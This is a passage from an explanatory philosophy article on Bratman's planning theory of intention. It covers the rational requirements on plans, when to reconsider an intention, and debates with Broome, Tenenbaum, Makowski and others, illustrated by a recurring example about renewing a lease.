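| Go to the post office at lunchtime | She is having lunch with a colleague |
| Go to the post office at four | She has a meeting until five |
| Go to the supermarket after work | She has a choir rehearsal |
| Buy one near the office before work | None |
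| Ask her colleague for one at lunch | None |

Ana only has to compare the last two options, which takes one comparison instead of the at least four needed to find the best of five. The shop is sure to have stamps, but she would have to get up earlier. She saves even more effort by not having to reopen her other plans. If she seriously considered the supermarket, she would have to think about whether to miss the rehearsal, and then perhaps who was relying on her for a lift home.

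Filtering out options that conflict with a plan saves effort only if spotting a conflict is much easier than weighing the options. Bratman and colleagues make this point about the filter in their design for a software agent, and it applies to people too. Ana can see at once that she can't be in two places at one o'clock. But the filter can also exclude the best option. The supermarket might have been the best choice overall, and she will never find out unless something makes her reconsider the rehearsal.

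Because intentions work this way, Bratman says they provide *framework reasons*. Ana's intention to post the letter makes ways of getting a stamp relevant, and her intention to go to the rehearsal makes the supermarket inadmissible. She then chooses among the remaining options based on her ordinary desires and beliefs. Neither intention strengthens the case for renewing the lease, so there is no bootstrapping.

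### Why the demand for means is strict

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman thinks it would be too weak, besides allowing bootstrapping, to treat Ana's intention to post the letter as just one more reason to buy a stamp. If the intention were one consideration among many, Ana could weigh it against the rain on Wednesday and reasonably decide to stay indoors, while still intending to post the letter and believing that she couldn't do so without going out. But that combination isn't reasonable, and however heavy the rain is, she has to either go out or change her plan.

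The demand also doesn't come from the value of what she intends. In *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) describes someone who decides at midnight, against his own better judgement, to buy a bottle of rum, and tracks down the one shop in town that will sell it to him. If he were still determined to buy the rum and knew that he had to go to that shop, but didn't intend to go, he would be making a further mistake. If he only *wanted* the rum, even very badly, he wouldn't be making this mistake, because it isn't irrational to want something and do nothing to get it.

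It would be odd to conclude that he ought to go to the shop. Wallace avoids this by borrowing the structure that Broome proposed for decisions to act at once:

- Rationality requires that (if he intends to buy the rum, and believes that he can do so only if he goes to the shop, he intends to go to the shop).

He can comply by intending to go to the shop or, better, by giving up on the rum. Philosophers call this the "wide-scope" reading, because "requires" governs everything in the brackets. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way states the requirement as follows: a person must either intend the means or not intend the end.

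### The pragmatic justification

Bratman's original explanation of these requirements is practical. Plans that conflict or have gaps are bad for coordination. If Ana intends to be both at her sister's and at work at six on Thursday, someone will wait for her in vain. If she never gets a stamp, her landlord will wait for a letter that doesn't come. Either way, she will have to think at the last moment, which deciding early was meant to spare her. Bratman calls the ability to settle on coordinating plans a "universal means" because it helps people achieve very different goals, so the justification doesn't depend on Ana having any particular goal, such as keeping her flat.

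This explains well why consistent and coherent plans are useful in general, but it is harder to explain what is wrong with a single lapse that does no harm. Suppose Ana's plans for Thursday conflict, but her sister has flu and is about to cancel anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Bratman's theory with rule-utilitarianism, on which people should follow the rules that produce the best overall results, and finds the same dilemma in both. If the benefits of the general practice give Ana a reason to conform in each case, then her intentions seem to create reasons after all, and the bootstrapping problem returns. If they don't, she may have good reason to keep up a pattern of reasoning that is sometimes irrational.

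In his 1987 book, Bratman tried to soften the second result by distinguishing an internal perspective on deliberation from an external one. Ana takes the internal perspective when she reasons within her existing plans, and the external one when she assesses her habits of reasoning. Bratman later adopted Broome's wide-scope formulation, which avoids treating intentions as reasons. He also argued that consistency and coherence make possible a form of self-governance that is valuable in itself. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) asks whether a planning agent who reflected on these norms would still accept them. The appeal to self-governance helps explain what could be wrong with Ana's harmless conflict, since she may lack something of value even if she keeps nobody waiting.

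Other philosophers deny that there are such requirements. Raz and Niko Kolodny call them a "myth", and Sergio Tenenbaum denies that future-directed intentions create requirements of their own. On this view, if Ana doesn't get a stamp, the only problem is that she had good reason to post the letter and now can't. That covers most ordinary cases. But the man who wants rum at midnight has no good reason to go to the shop, so these critics must say that he does nothing wrong by staying on the sofa while still fully intending to buy the rum. Wallace's description of him as irrational seems more accurate.

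### Deriving the requirements from belief

Broome suggests that logic is enough to explain why Ana must intend the means. In his view, to intend something is to be set to make a proposition true. Ana is set to make it true that she posts the letter, and this can be true only if she gets a stamp, so she must be set to make that true as well. Wallace finds this elegant, but objects that it doesn't properly distinguish means from unavoidable side effects. Ana can't walk to the postbox without wearing down her shoes a little, but she needn't intend to wear them down.

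Wallace and several others appeal to belief instead. Bratman named their approach "cognitivism about practical reason" in a review of a book by Velleman. Velleman holds that intentions are a kind of belief and that practical reasoning is a kind of theoretical reasoning, which people use to work out what is true. Kieran Setiya has defended a more modest version, on which some requirements on intentions come from requirements on beliefs. This version is compatible with Davidson's point that reasons for reefing a sail differ from evidence that one will reef it.

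The argument is simplest for consistency. Suppose that intending to do something involves believing that one will. If Ana intends to work until seven and to catch the last collection, she believes that she will do both. If she also believes that she can't do both, her beliefs can't all be true. This inconsistency is a mistake even if no one is relying on her, so it doesn't matter whether her sister has flu. The argument also explains why conflicting desires are acceptable, since wanting to do something doesn't involve believing that one will.

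The American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in the 1970s that means-end coherence follows in a similar way. Ana believes that she will post the letter and that she can't do so without buying a stamp. If she neither intends nor expects to buy one, she has failed to draw the obvious conclusion that she will.

Bratman objects that this governs only Ana's beliefs. She could complete them by expecting that she will buy a stamp, without intending to buy one. An expectation is sometimes enough. If her sister always gives her stamps on Wednesdays, Ana can rely on that and needn't do anything. The difficulty arises when she will have a stamp only if she decides to get one.

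Wallace's version addresses this case by including the need for an intention among her beliefs. As Brunero sets it out, a person who fails to intend the necessary means has three beliefs that can't all be true. In Ana's case they are:

1. It is possible that she will post the letter.
2. It is possible that she will post the letter only if she also intends to get a stamp.
3. She does not intend to get a stamp.

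This also deals with the shoe example, because Ana doesn't believe that she has to *intend* to wear her shoes down. It assumes only that people believe they *can* do what they intend, which even the forgetful cyclist believes.

Brunero has three objections. The first, which is close to Bratman's, is that Ana could make her beliefs consistent by wrongly coming to believe that she intends to get a stamp. Wallace replies that people's beliefs about their intentions normally match the intentions themselves. Brunero answers that they match because the beliefs follow the intentions. Ana has to form the intention first, and a requirement on her beliefs doesn't explain why she must form it.

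Brunero next objects that Ana could give up the first belief and declare it impossible to post the letter. This would be a bad excuse, because she could easily buy a stamp. One could say that posting it is impossible *given* that she doesn't intend to get a stamp. But people can intend what they believe to be impossible in that sense, and they do so whenever they knowingly neglect the means to an end they still have.

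Finally, Alice doesn't notice that she has no intention of studying, so she lacks the third belief, and Wallace's argument doesn't show that anything is wrong with her. Harman's argument does better, since Alice has at least failed to conclude that she will study. But it is unclear how serious a failure this is. In *Comment on Raz*, Wallace concedes that people's beliefs may contain many hidden inconsistencies, and that these create no particular pressure to revise anything until people find them. If so, it is hard to see why Alice's failure to draw a conclusion should explain what is wrong with her plan.

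Bratman also objects to Velleman's proposal that the belief leads to action because people have a general tendency to do what they expect themselves to do. On this proposal, a person who expects to trip over a step should be just as strongly motivated to trip, which Bratman calls "the problem of promiscuity". Harman, in his later work, and Setiya avoid this by counting a belief as an intention only if it can guide and motivate action through practical thought.

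The cyclist remains a problem for anyone who bases the requirement that intentions be consistent on the belief that one *will* act. He intends to stop at the bookstore without believing that he will, yet it would be irrational for him to intend to ride straight home as well. Some cognitivists reply that he intends only to *try* to stop. But if he is forgetful enough, he may not believe that he will even try. Setiya has suggested that belief comes in degrees, and that forming an intention makes a person more confident of acting than he would otherwise be. That seems plausible, but it weakens the argument for strict consistency. Someone can be 40 per cent confident that he will stop at the bookstore and 40 per cent confident that he will ride straight home, while knowing that he can't do both, and his beliefs will still be consistent.

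## How an intention resists reconsideration

Ana's planning saves her effort only if she mostly leaves Monday's decision alone. If she asked herself again on Tuesday whether to renew the lease, and again on Wednesday while buying the stamp, she would have gained little by deciding on Monday. Philosophers call reopening a question like this *reconsideration*, and they call an intention's resistance to it *stability*.

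A person can think about a decision without reconsidering it. Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, describes idly going back over the reasons for a decision with no thought of changing his mind. He would be reconsidering only if he seriously reopened the question of whether the decision was justified. Hatzistavrou uses this distinction to clarify Raz's idea of exclusionary reasons. A sound decision gives Ana reason not to reopen the question, but she can still think about the considerations against it, such as the bigger kitchen across the road.

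Davidson compared an intention about the future to an interim report on which action seems desirable given what the person now believes. If those beliefs turn out to be wrong, there is generally no reason to go ahead. On this view, an intention is only as stable as the reasons behind it. Bratman objects that it is often reasonable to act on an intention that one would reasonably have dropped if one had reconsidered it.

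That sounds odd, but Livingston (1993), in *Le dilemme de Bratman*, explains why a planner might be driven to it. If people stick to their plans whatever happens, they will often act foolishly, because they can't foresee the conditions in which they will act. But if they may drop a plan whenever it no longer looks best, only their reasoning at the last moment counts, and the planning was a waste of time. Bratman answers that people need to reconsider some plans and leave others alone. He then has to explain what makes it reasonable not to reconsider a particular plan.

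### Three ways of leaving a question closed

Bratman distinguishes three ways of not reconsidering. Usually people do it by habit, without thinking about it. On Tuesday Ana passes an estate agent's window and sees a flat much like hers for slightly less rent. She walks on, thinking about the dentist. She never considered whether to reopen the lease, so she didn't decide to ignore the advertisement.

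Ana could also rely on a general policy, such as never reopening decisions about money after ten at night. If doubts about the rent come to her at eleven on Tuesday, she remembers the policy and goes to sleep. She thinks about the matter briefly, but she doesn't have to decide whether this particular doubt is worth considering. Hatzistavrou says something similar about personal rules. If a man treats giving up smoking as an open question whenever he wants a cigarette, he doesn't really have a rule against smoking.

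Finally, a person can deliberately decide not to reopen the question. Livingston retells Bratman's example of a politician who plans to attack his rival on a certain point in a televised debate. The rival then argues that point unusually well, and the politician wonders whether to go ahead. He has no time to rethink the attack properly, his team prepared it carefully, he knows it by heart, and anything he improvised might go badly. So he sticks to the plan, although he would have reconsidered it with more time. He has deliberated about whether to reconsider the attack, but not about its merits.

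Habit is the basic case because deliberately deciding whether to reconsider uses up the time and attention that planning was meant to save. Bratman says that anyone who regularly stopped to do this with care would get "hopelessly tangled up". Following a policy takes less time and attention, but Ana still has to notice that the policy applies, and she can't deliberate about everything she might notice. By 1992 Bratman no longer treats policies separately and uses "habits of reconsideration" to cover policies, habits, strategies and the ways people spot problems.

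### What a review costs

Reconsidering an intention takes time, and it also means rethinking the other plans people have built around it. By Wednesday Ana has told her landlord to expect the letter, booked a decorator and bought a stamp. To seriously reconsider staying, she has to think about where else she could live, whether she can cancel the decorator and what to say to the landlord. She may also upset arrangements that depend on her staying.

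Suppose Ana learns something that bears on her plan. Bratman asks what she would conclude if she reconsidered. If she would reach the same conclusion, it is a "wouldn't-change" case. If she would reasonably drop the plan, it is a "would-change" case, and he then asks whether the improvement would be worth the time and effort of reconsidering. Say that on Thursday she hears about roadworks that make Mill Street a minute slower than Church Street. She would switch if she thought it over, but thinking it over would take her more than a minute. In this "not-worth-it" case, it is reasonable for her to take Mill Street, even though she would have chosen Church Street if she had been starting from scratch.

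Ana usually can't tell in advance which sort of case she is in, so she has to go by the chances. One can express this as a simple rule, on which she should reconsider only if

p × g > c

where *p* is the chance that reconsidering will improve the plan, *g* is the gain if it does, and *c* is the cost of reconsidering. Take some invented figures. Ana has 100 plans, and a review of any of them costs 3 minutes. A review would save her 20 minutes on each of five plans and nothing on the other 95. For a plan picked at random, then, *p* is 0.05 and *p* × *g* is 1 minute, which is less than the 3 minutes a review costs. Here are three habits she might have:

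| Habit | Cost of reviews (minutes) | Gain (minutes) | Net (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 100 plans | 300 | 100 | −200 |
| Review none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review 10 that seem to have a problem, including 4 of the 5 | 30 | 80 | +50 |

Among the ten plans that catch Ana's attention, *p* is 0.4 and *p* × *g* is 8 minutes, so those reviews are worthwhile on average. She still spends 18 minutes on six plans that didn't need a review, and she misses one that did. Reviewing exactly the right five would gain her a net 85 minutes, but she would have to know the results of the reviews before she began. Cariani makes the same point about machines in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*. A check on whether to deliberate has to use fewer resources than deliberating, and if it always predicted the outcome correctly, there would be no need to deliberate.

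The check for whether a plan needs review must also be quick. If Ana paused for half a minute to make it for each of her 100 plans, the pauses would take 50 minutes and she would lose everything she had gained. The rule is therefore more useful for comparing habits than as a calculation for Ana to make on her way to the postbox.

An unnecessary review wastes time, and it can also make the plan worse. The philosopher Richard Holton defends the stability of intentions on the grounds that information and attention are scarce. A person may have enough of both when she makes a plan but too little of one or the other when she has to carry it out. Ana had the lease, her bank statements and a quiet kitchen on Monday evening, but at six on Thursday she will be carrying a bag, have a headache and be relying on her memory of the figures. If she decided again then, she would probably decide less well,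 even if deciding took no time or effort.

This argument gives Ana no reason to stick to a plan when she is better placed to judge it than when she made it. If she had decided in a hurry on Monday and had the lease in front of her on Wednesday, the argument would favour reconsidering. One of Ferrero's conditions for relying on a past decision also allows for this.

### What should prompt a review

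The third habit in the table works only because Ana picks the right plans to review. She should watch for new information that bears on her reasons, a failed assumption behind her plan, and a conflict with another of her plans.

New information doesn't always call for reconsideration. If Ana finds another reason to stay in her flat, she can carry on as before. Bratman contrasts this with the case of someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds, on arriving, that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he has enough money with him. Or, on the way, he hears about a string quartet he could listen to instead. He can still go to the theatre, and perhaps he should, but the case for going is weaker than he thought, or he has an option he never considered. Bratman calls such discoveries "prima facie triggers" of reconsideration. A change in what someone wants can have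 the same effect. Cariani describes a man with tickets for a Broadway musical who might reconsider going because he has stopped enjoying musicals.

Other discoveries require Ana to reconsider. If she learns that a postal strike will prevent her from posting anything on Thursday, she can't rationally go on intending to post the letter that day, because her intentions have to be consistent with her beliefs. Bratman says that a discovery of this kind obliges a person to reconsider straight away. After the news that the council will demolish her building, she could still post the letter, but there would be no point, because her plan assumed that there would be a flat to live in.

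Two plans can conflict even when nothing is wrong with either. Suppose the choir moves its rehearsal to six on Thursday. Ana's plans no longer satisfy strong consistency, so she has to change one of them. But if she can post the letter at lunchtime, she needn't reconsider her decision about the lease.

As Livingston explains, Bratman distinguishes problems *posed by* a plan from problems *for* a plan. A lecturer's plan to give a talk poses the problem of whether to sit or stand, which he can settle without doubting the plan itself. If he wakes up with a fever and a sore throat, he has a problem for the plan, because he must ask whether to give the talk at all. Bratman suggests that people with reasonable habits normally reconsider a plan only when they meet a problem for it.

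Livingston thinks this is right but more demanding than it sounds, because telling the two apart can take a lot of inference. If one shop has run out of stamps, Ana needs another shop. If every shop has run out, her plan itself is at risk, and she may have to work through all the alternatives to find out which is true. He is more doubtful about Bratman's further suggestion that reasonable people take a good opportunity to rethink a plan when a lot depends on it. For example, everyone wants to avoid insomnia and has plenty of time in bed to think about how, but a person who lies there asking how to fall asleep already has a problem.

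### Judging the habit and then the act

Since most nonreconsideration comes from habit, Bratman evaluates it indirectly. Habits of reconsideration are reasonable if their expected long-term effect on satisfying the person's rational desires is above some threshold, even if other habits would be better. When Ana leaves a plan alone because of a reasonable habit, it is reasonable of her to do so. If it was also reasonable to form the intention, and has been reasonable ever since not to reconsider it, it is reasonable to act on it. Bratman calls this account "two-tier" because he judges habits by their consequences and each instance of nonreconsideration by the habit that produced it.

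In the example with 100 plans, Ana failed to review one plan that she should have reviewed, and she lost 20 minutes as a result. Seen in isolation, this was a mistake. On the two-tier account, it was still reasonable for her to carry on, because she was relying on a good habit.

Bratman also requires that the intention was reasonable to form, so good habits of leaving decisions alone can't make up for a bad decision. Ana was furious when she decided to give up the flat, and her habits, however sensible, can't make it reasonable for her to act on that decision. The same goes for the politician if his planned attack was foolish from the start, even if he was right not to rethink it in the middle of a debate.

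A habit of keeping to settled plans has benefits beyond saving time. Bratman notes that people are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who doesn't readily reconsider such arrangements, and to go out of their way to keep the appointment. The habit also helps with a person's own projects. Someone starting to write a book can more easily justify the early sacrifices if she knows she won't rethink the whole project at every small discovery. These benefits favour more stability than saving time alone would.

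The reasons for having stable intentions don't determine exactly how stable they should be. In Bratman's 1987 book, a person who is always alert for dangers in her surroundings hears a smog alert and reconsiders a trip to the library. Her alertness may keep her out of trouble, but it may also make her fearful in a way that harms her in the long run. Along similar lines, researchers have since compared "cautious" software agents, which reconsider constantly, with "bold" ones, which finish a plan before reconsidering.

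Livingston objects to judging single acts by the habits behind them. He imagines someone who, through bad reasoning, wrongly concludes that he has hit an insurmountable obstacle and starts rethinking an entire project in which he has invested a great deal that he can't recover. On Bratman's account, this mistake doesn't count against him as long as his habits are good in general. Livingston would judge the episode directly, by a revised principle that reconsidering or not reconsidering is rational if and only if the person's reasons support it at least as well as they support the alternative. He adds that nobody can work out the long-term consequences of a habit that is hard even to describe.

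He is right that the man in his example has reasoned badly, and good habits are a poor defence against that. But his principle is harder to apply to Ana as she passes the estate agent's window, because she isn't doing any reasoning that one could assess. Livingston replies that people criticise each other for thoughtless behaviour all the time. They do, but they usually tell each other to pay more attention in future, which is a criticism of the habit.

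### The charge of rule-worship

Rule-utilitarianism has the same two-tier structure, and J. J. C. Smart raised an objection to it. Suppose that a rule of keeping promises has good consequences overall, but that breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would have better consequences than keeping it. A rule-utilitarian says that one should keep the promise anyway. Smart called this "superstitious rule-worship". He argued that if the only point of the rule is its good consequences, there is no reason to follow it when one can see that breaking it would be better.

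Ana can ask the same question about her habits. Suppose that on Thursday at six it is hailing, and she has just learned that her landlord will be in her office tomorrow morning and is willing to take the letter then. She would obviously do better to drop her plan of walking to the postbox, even allowing for the trouble of thinking again. If her habits would lead her to go anyway, and she values them only for their results, it is hard to see why she should follow them.

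One reply is that any good habit contains an escape clause for obvious cases. Bratman thinks this is normally true but doesn't want to rely on it, because a habit without such a clause might sometimes have better consequences. Instead he restricts the two-tier account to cases in which Ana faces a prima facie trigger and her habits determine whether she reconsiders. If it is obvious to her that reconsidering would be worth it, that alone obliges her to reconsider, whatever her habits, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement, as people often do when facing temptation.

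This gives the right answer about the hail, but it depends heavily on what counts as "obvious". If Ana has to think hard about whether the case is obvious, she is already close to reconsidering. The restriction avoids this only if it applies to things she can see more or less at a glance. In less clear cases she will sometimes act on her habits when she would have done better to reconsider. Bratman can accept that, since in those cases a person doesn't know that following the habit is a mistake, and so can't accuse herself of worshipping it.

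Edward McClennen, an American philosopher who worked on rational choice over time, would drop the restriction, at least as Bratman reads him. Without it, if a policy of sticking to one's plans is worth having for some range of cases, one should follow it throughout that range, even when it is obvious at the time that one would do better to stop. McClennen argues that people have to coordinate with their own later selves as well as with other people. Ana may benefit on Monday from being the sort of person who will carry on regardless on Thursday, but she can't have that benefit if she feels free on Thursday to do whatever then looks best. His test case is a puzzle about a billionaire who pays people for intending to drink a toxin.

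Bratman agrees that coordination has benefits beyond saving thought, but not that these can justify going ahead when one can see, at the time, an overwhelming case against doing so. His own footnotes suggest that McClennen's view is less rigid than the label "unrestricted" implies, since McClennen requires that both the earlier and later self can reasonably expect to benefit from the policy.

DeHelian and McClennen replied that Bratman had described the wrong view. They say that McClennen was defending a further alternative, which reduces Smart's problem just as Bratman's restriction does, and that nothing in Bratman's account of plans stops him from adopting it. Their complaint about labels is fair, but they claim only that the alternative reduces the problem, not that it removes it. Anyone who tells Ana to carry on when she can see that stopping would be better still has to explain what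 she gains on Thursday by carrying on.

Smith (1992), in *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions*, doubts that stability depends on such habits and regards it as a by-product of scheduling. Anything whose reasoning takes time and resources has to put its tasks in some order, and whatever it isn't working on stays as it was. On Tuesday Ana has the dentist, her job and supper to think about, and her decision about the lease stays settled simply because she hasn't got round to reconsidering it. Smith also denies that reflection can override every rule of practical reasoning. He therefore sees no basis for Bratman's suggestion that the restricted account suits reflective people, while designers of a planning machine could reasonably use the unrestricted one.

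Scheduling probably explains much of why Ana doesn't reconsider the lease on Tuesday. It explains less if she still doesn't reconsider it on Wednesday evening, when she is sitting on a train with nothing to do. If her schedule ranks settled questions below open ones, and even below looking out of the window, that ranking looks very much like one of Bratman's habits.

### Plans that people simply drop

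All of this assumes that people reconsider an intention before giving it up. Bratman made that assumption in his 1987 book to keep things simple, but admitted in a note that in an earthquake he might just abandon his plan to play bridge that night. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that life is full of such disruptions, mostly minor ones, especially in travel, business and politics. If Ana's sister rings from hospital on Wednesday, Ana will get in a taxi and reasonably drop her plan to go to choir rehearsal without first considering whether to keep it.

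Makowski distinguishes two ideas that Bratman conflates in his early work. *Inertia* is the passive tendency of an intention to last until the time of action unless something interferes, while *reasonable stability* also includes a readiness to reconsider when that is called for. Makowski objects that Bratman's main supports for stability all favour inertia: the snowball effect of having begun to act, the effort of reconsidering, and people's general tendency not to reconsider. They suit simple intentions in settled surroundings better than complicated plans in changing ones.

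He therefore adds a norm of *plasticity*, which he takes from the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Kotarbiński. A planner should be ready to modify her plans as her surroundings change, so she must deliberately leave some of the means open and have substitutes in mind. Makowski applies the norm to plans, which link several intentions together, rather than to single intentions. His example is a holiday in Japan. If his usual airline goes on strike, he flies with another. If a tsunami floods the area he meant to visit, he can go to Singapore, since Japan was part of a larger plan to see Asia. He contrasts this with Mark, a businessman who prepares his company for a merger and considers no other possibility. The other company pulls out when it finds a better opportunity, and Mark's company loses heavily on its preparations.

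One might object that abandoning plans so readily is irrational. In his later work, Bratman says there is something irrational about a person who intends to do something later, supports that intention throughout, and then abandons it when the time comes. He connects this with self-governance, or being in charge of one's own life over time. Makowski replies that plasticity is for cases where the person has an overriding reason to change course, and adds that self-governance should not depend on living somewhere stable.

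The reply is convincing, and so is the complaint that Bratman's account leaves out plans that people drop without thinking. Makowski's examples fit the complaint less well. Someone who works out that she could go to Singapore instead has reconsidered at least part of her plan. Mark's mistake was that he had prepared no alternative to the merger, not that he failed to drop it quickly enough. Plasticity is perhaps most useful as advice about how to make a plan. If Ana knows on Monday that there are postboxes in both Mill Street and Church Street, and on Thursday she finds the Mill Street one taped up, she can post the letter in Church Street without reconsidering whether to renew the lease.

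## When it is rational to keep an intention

Ana can easily act on Monday's decision as long as her habits keep the lease a closed question. But suppose that at six on Thursday she is tired and gloomy about money, and would decide to move somewhere cheaper if she reconsidered. She doesn't reconsider, and she posts the letter. Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, asks how this can be rational from her own point of view when she acts. From that point of view she would favour moving if she thought about it, and it seems odd that this should count for nothing just because she didn't.

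Even ordinary cases raise a version of this worry. In *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum describe someone who decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch and buys one at noon. If he is simply following his morning decision, his earlier self seems to be controlling him.

Hinchman, like Davidson, denies that a decision is a promise to oneself. If Ana deliberated again on Thursday and decided to move, Monday's decision would no longer bind her, and she would make no mistake in dropping it. Hinchman also distinguishes her decision from that of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Ulysses planned to restrain his later self by force. On Monday, Ana expects that on Thursday she will go along with the plan and regard this as reasonable, even though she knows that by then she may not agree with it.

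Ana might answer the question differently on Thursday even if nothing had changed, because her reasons had allowed either answer all along. She might also answer it differently because her preferences had shifted, and that case needs separate treatment.

### When nothing has changed

In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum argues that future-directed intentions create no rational requirements of their own. Where they seem to, the requirement comes from what the person judges she should do, or from something she is already doing. He finds the clearest practical incoherence in action. Adapting an example of Anscombe's, he imagines a man who mends a water pipe with one hand while making holes in it with a pick-axe in the other. Tenenbaum doesn't see why a conflict between two intentions should be incoherent if they never threaten to produce action like this.

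He considers four requirements that would refute this view. Each allows exceptions in special circumstances:

- **Not reconsidering.** A person should be disposed not to reconsider her intentions.
- **Not abandoning without reconsidering.** She should not drop an intention unless she has reconsidered it.
- **Not changing one's mind gratuitously.** Having reconsidered is not enough by itself to justify dropping an intention.
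- **Taking the means.** If she intends an end, she must intend the means to it.

Tenenbaum sets the first aside because the best argument for it appeals to people's limited time and information, as in Holton's defence of stability. The middle two are *persistence requirements*, which philosophers have tried to derive from the nature of intention itself.

To test whether an intention creates a requirement of its own, Tenenbaum imagines planning a holiday. He judges that it would be good to go away in December and that several cities would be equally good, and he settles on Paris. A few days later his pay arrives and he buys a nonrefundable ticket, then makes further preparations. Before he settles on Paris, anything he is required to do follows from his judgement that he should go somewhere. Once he has bought the ticket, Paris is the better choice because going elsewhere would waste the money.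 The intention could create a requirement of its own only in the few days between settling on Paris and paying. If he switches to London during those days for no reason, he will have an equally good holiday, and Tenenbaum finds nothing wrong with switching.

He supports this by comparing intentions with beliefs, which also tend to last. People would learn very little if beliefs didn't last, but there doesn't seem to be a separate rule that one must keep them. If Ana read on the postbox that the last collection is at half past six, she shouldn't come to believe on Wednesday that it isn't, because the evidence she had on Tuesday still supports that time. It isn't irrational for her to forget the time once she no longer needs it, as people forget old phone numbers.

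The parallel is less secure when the evidence allows more than one attitude. Suppose two jurors have heard the same evidence in a difficult case, and one reasonably believes that the defendant is guilty while the other reasonably suspends judgement. The first juror then becomes a more cautious person overnight and suspends judgement too. Tenenbaum argues that if two people can reasonably differ in this way, one person can reasonably differ from himself a day earlier. He admits that this isn't decisive, since someone could insist that the juror must have noticed something new, or a mistake in his reasoning, before changing his mind.

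Intentions might still differ from beliefs, since people can form them to settle a question that their reasons leave open. In an example Tenenbaum takes from Bratman, a driver approaches a fork where both branches are equally good, decides to go left, and then goes right for no particular reason. One can argue that he must have made a mistake. If he had a reason to decide to go left, he had a reason to go left, and if he had no reason, he shouldn't have decided to. Tenenbaum replies that the driver had *sufficient* reason to go left, which made the decision reasonable, but not *decisive* reason, which would have made it wrong to go right. Deciding early spared him from thinking at the fork with impatient drivers behind him. Intentions only need to tend to last to provide this benefit, and they can do so without any requirement to keep them.

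That seems right about the fork, and about Ana's choice between Mill Street and Church Street. It is harder to accept when the options matter and aren't equal. Philosophers call two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they aren't equally good, so a small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice. Tenenbaum's example is Larry, who can become a professional footballer or a stay-at-home father. He chooses football and spends $200 on a ball and a net. The next day he rings the manager of Barcelona to say he is staying at home instead, which means spending $200 on an instructional DVD. Since $200 is too little to settle such a choice, each decision is permissible on its own, but Larry seems to have been foolish.

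Tenenbaum thinks this impression is misleading. He changes the story so that Larry mishears a phone call, believes that the team has dropped him, and so gives up football. When a second call clears up the mistake, Larry immediately decides to stay at home. Tenenbaum finds this Larry just as foolish or sensible as the first, although he had a good reason for abandoning his intention. It isn't obvious that most people would judge the two alike, since the second Larry wasted his money through bad luck. Tenenbaum's other explanation is more convincing. If Larry kept switching, at a cost of $200 each time, he would ruin himself, and people suspect that he is the sort to do so. But a rule against switching too often doesn't forbid switching once, just as someone who would make a fool of himself by accepting every drink at a party needn't refuse them all.

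If this is correct, the requirement to take the means is not independent either. Tenenbaum may drop Paris without a reason in the days before he buys the ticket, so it is hard to see why he must buy it, as long as he goes somewhere. He accepts that people must take the means to what they are *already* doing. For example, a man shopping for bread has to join the queue at the till. But if someone knowingly neglects the necessary means to a later end and does nothing else towards it, Tenenbaum finds this hard to distinguish from having given up the end. This reply is better than simply denying that the man on the sofa who intends to buy rum is irrational, because it gives a reason to doubt that he still intends to buy it.

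### Broome's persistence requirement

Broome disagrees about dropping intentions. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, sets out the version in Broome's 2013 book, which develops his earlier idea that a person must carry out an intention unless she repudiates it:

- Rationality requires that (if a person intends at one time to do something, and no *cancelling event* occurs before a later time, then at the later time she still intends to do it or is reconsidering whether to do it).

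Cancelling events include reconsidering the question, coming to believe that one has already done the thing, and coming to believe that one can't do it. Ana satisfies Broome's requirement if she thinks about the lease on Wednesday and changes her mind, but she violates it if her intention disappears while she is at work without any such event. The requirement therefore makes forgetting an intention a failure of rationality.

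Tenenbaum considers this implausible. He imagines a drive with fifty forks, each with two equally good branches. Deciding fifty times on the road would make him tired and irritable, so he decides in advance, knowing that he will remember about forty of his decisions. Making the other ten again on the road won't bother him. If forgetting were irrational, and people had reason to avoid being irrational, the ten decisions he will forget would give him a reason not to plan the drive. If the reasons for planning were otherwise only slightly stronger than the reasons against, this extra reason would mean that he should not plan. It is hard to believe that anyone should refuse to plan because they expect to forget some of their decisions.

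Altner makes the opposite objection, that the requirement is too weak. He adapts Sartre's story of a French student during the German occupation who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. In Altner's version the student is a woman, Paula, who sees the options as incommensurable. In the morning she decides to fight. In the evening she feels regret about her mother, reconsiders, and decides to stay. The next morning she is ashamed of abandoning her political ideals and reconsiders again. She could continue this "brute shuffling", as Altner calls it, until it is too late to do either. Yet she meets Broome's requirement, because she reconsiders each time before dropping her intention.

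Broome could reply that Paula should notice how much time she is wasting and form a further intention not to reconsider. But if her mother's health then gets much worse, she should reconsider, and the further intention would hinder that. Altner proposes that a person should reconsider in light of new information if and only if it would have affected her overall assessment when she first deliberated. Paula learns nothing from her recurring regret that she hadn't already taken into account, so she should leave her decision alone, but knowing of her mother's decline might have changed it.

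This is a sensible test, but endless shuffling doesn't show that anyone needs it. Paula believes that she ought to do one thing or the other, so if she shuffles until she can do neither, she fails by her own standard. Tenenbaum can therefore criticise the pattern without criticising any single change of mind within it. The remaining dispute is whether there is anything wrong with Paula if she changes her mind just once, without a new reason, and then stays with her mother.

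### Governing oneself over time

Bratman thinks that Sartre's student would lose self-governance *over time* if he switched. According to *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017), people govern themselves at a given time when they act from a coherent standpoint, that is, from plans and values that make clear where they stand. The student can do this on both days, since each choice expresses something he values. But self-governance over time also requires his choices to be connected in the way that the stages of a planned activity are, which they are only if he sticks with his first decision.

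A person can give up part of a plan and keep the rest. Someone who moves from criminal law to tort law but still plans to earn a law degree governs herself over time a little less than if she had also stayed in criminal law. But if she has learned something that gives her conclusive reason to move, staying would be stubborn and would not count as self-governance.

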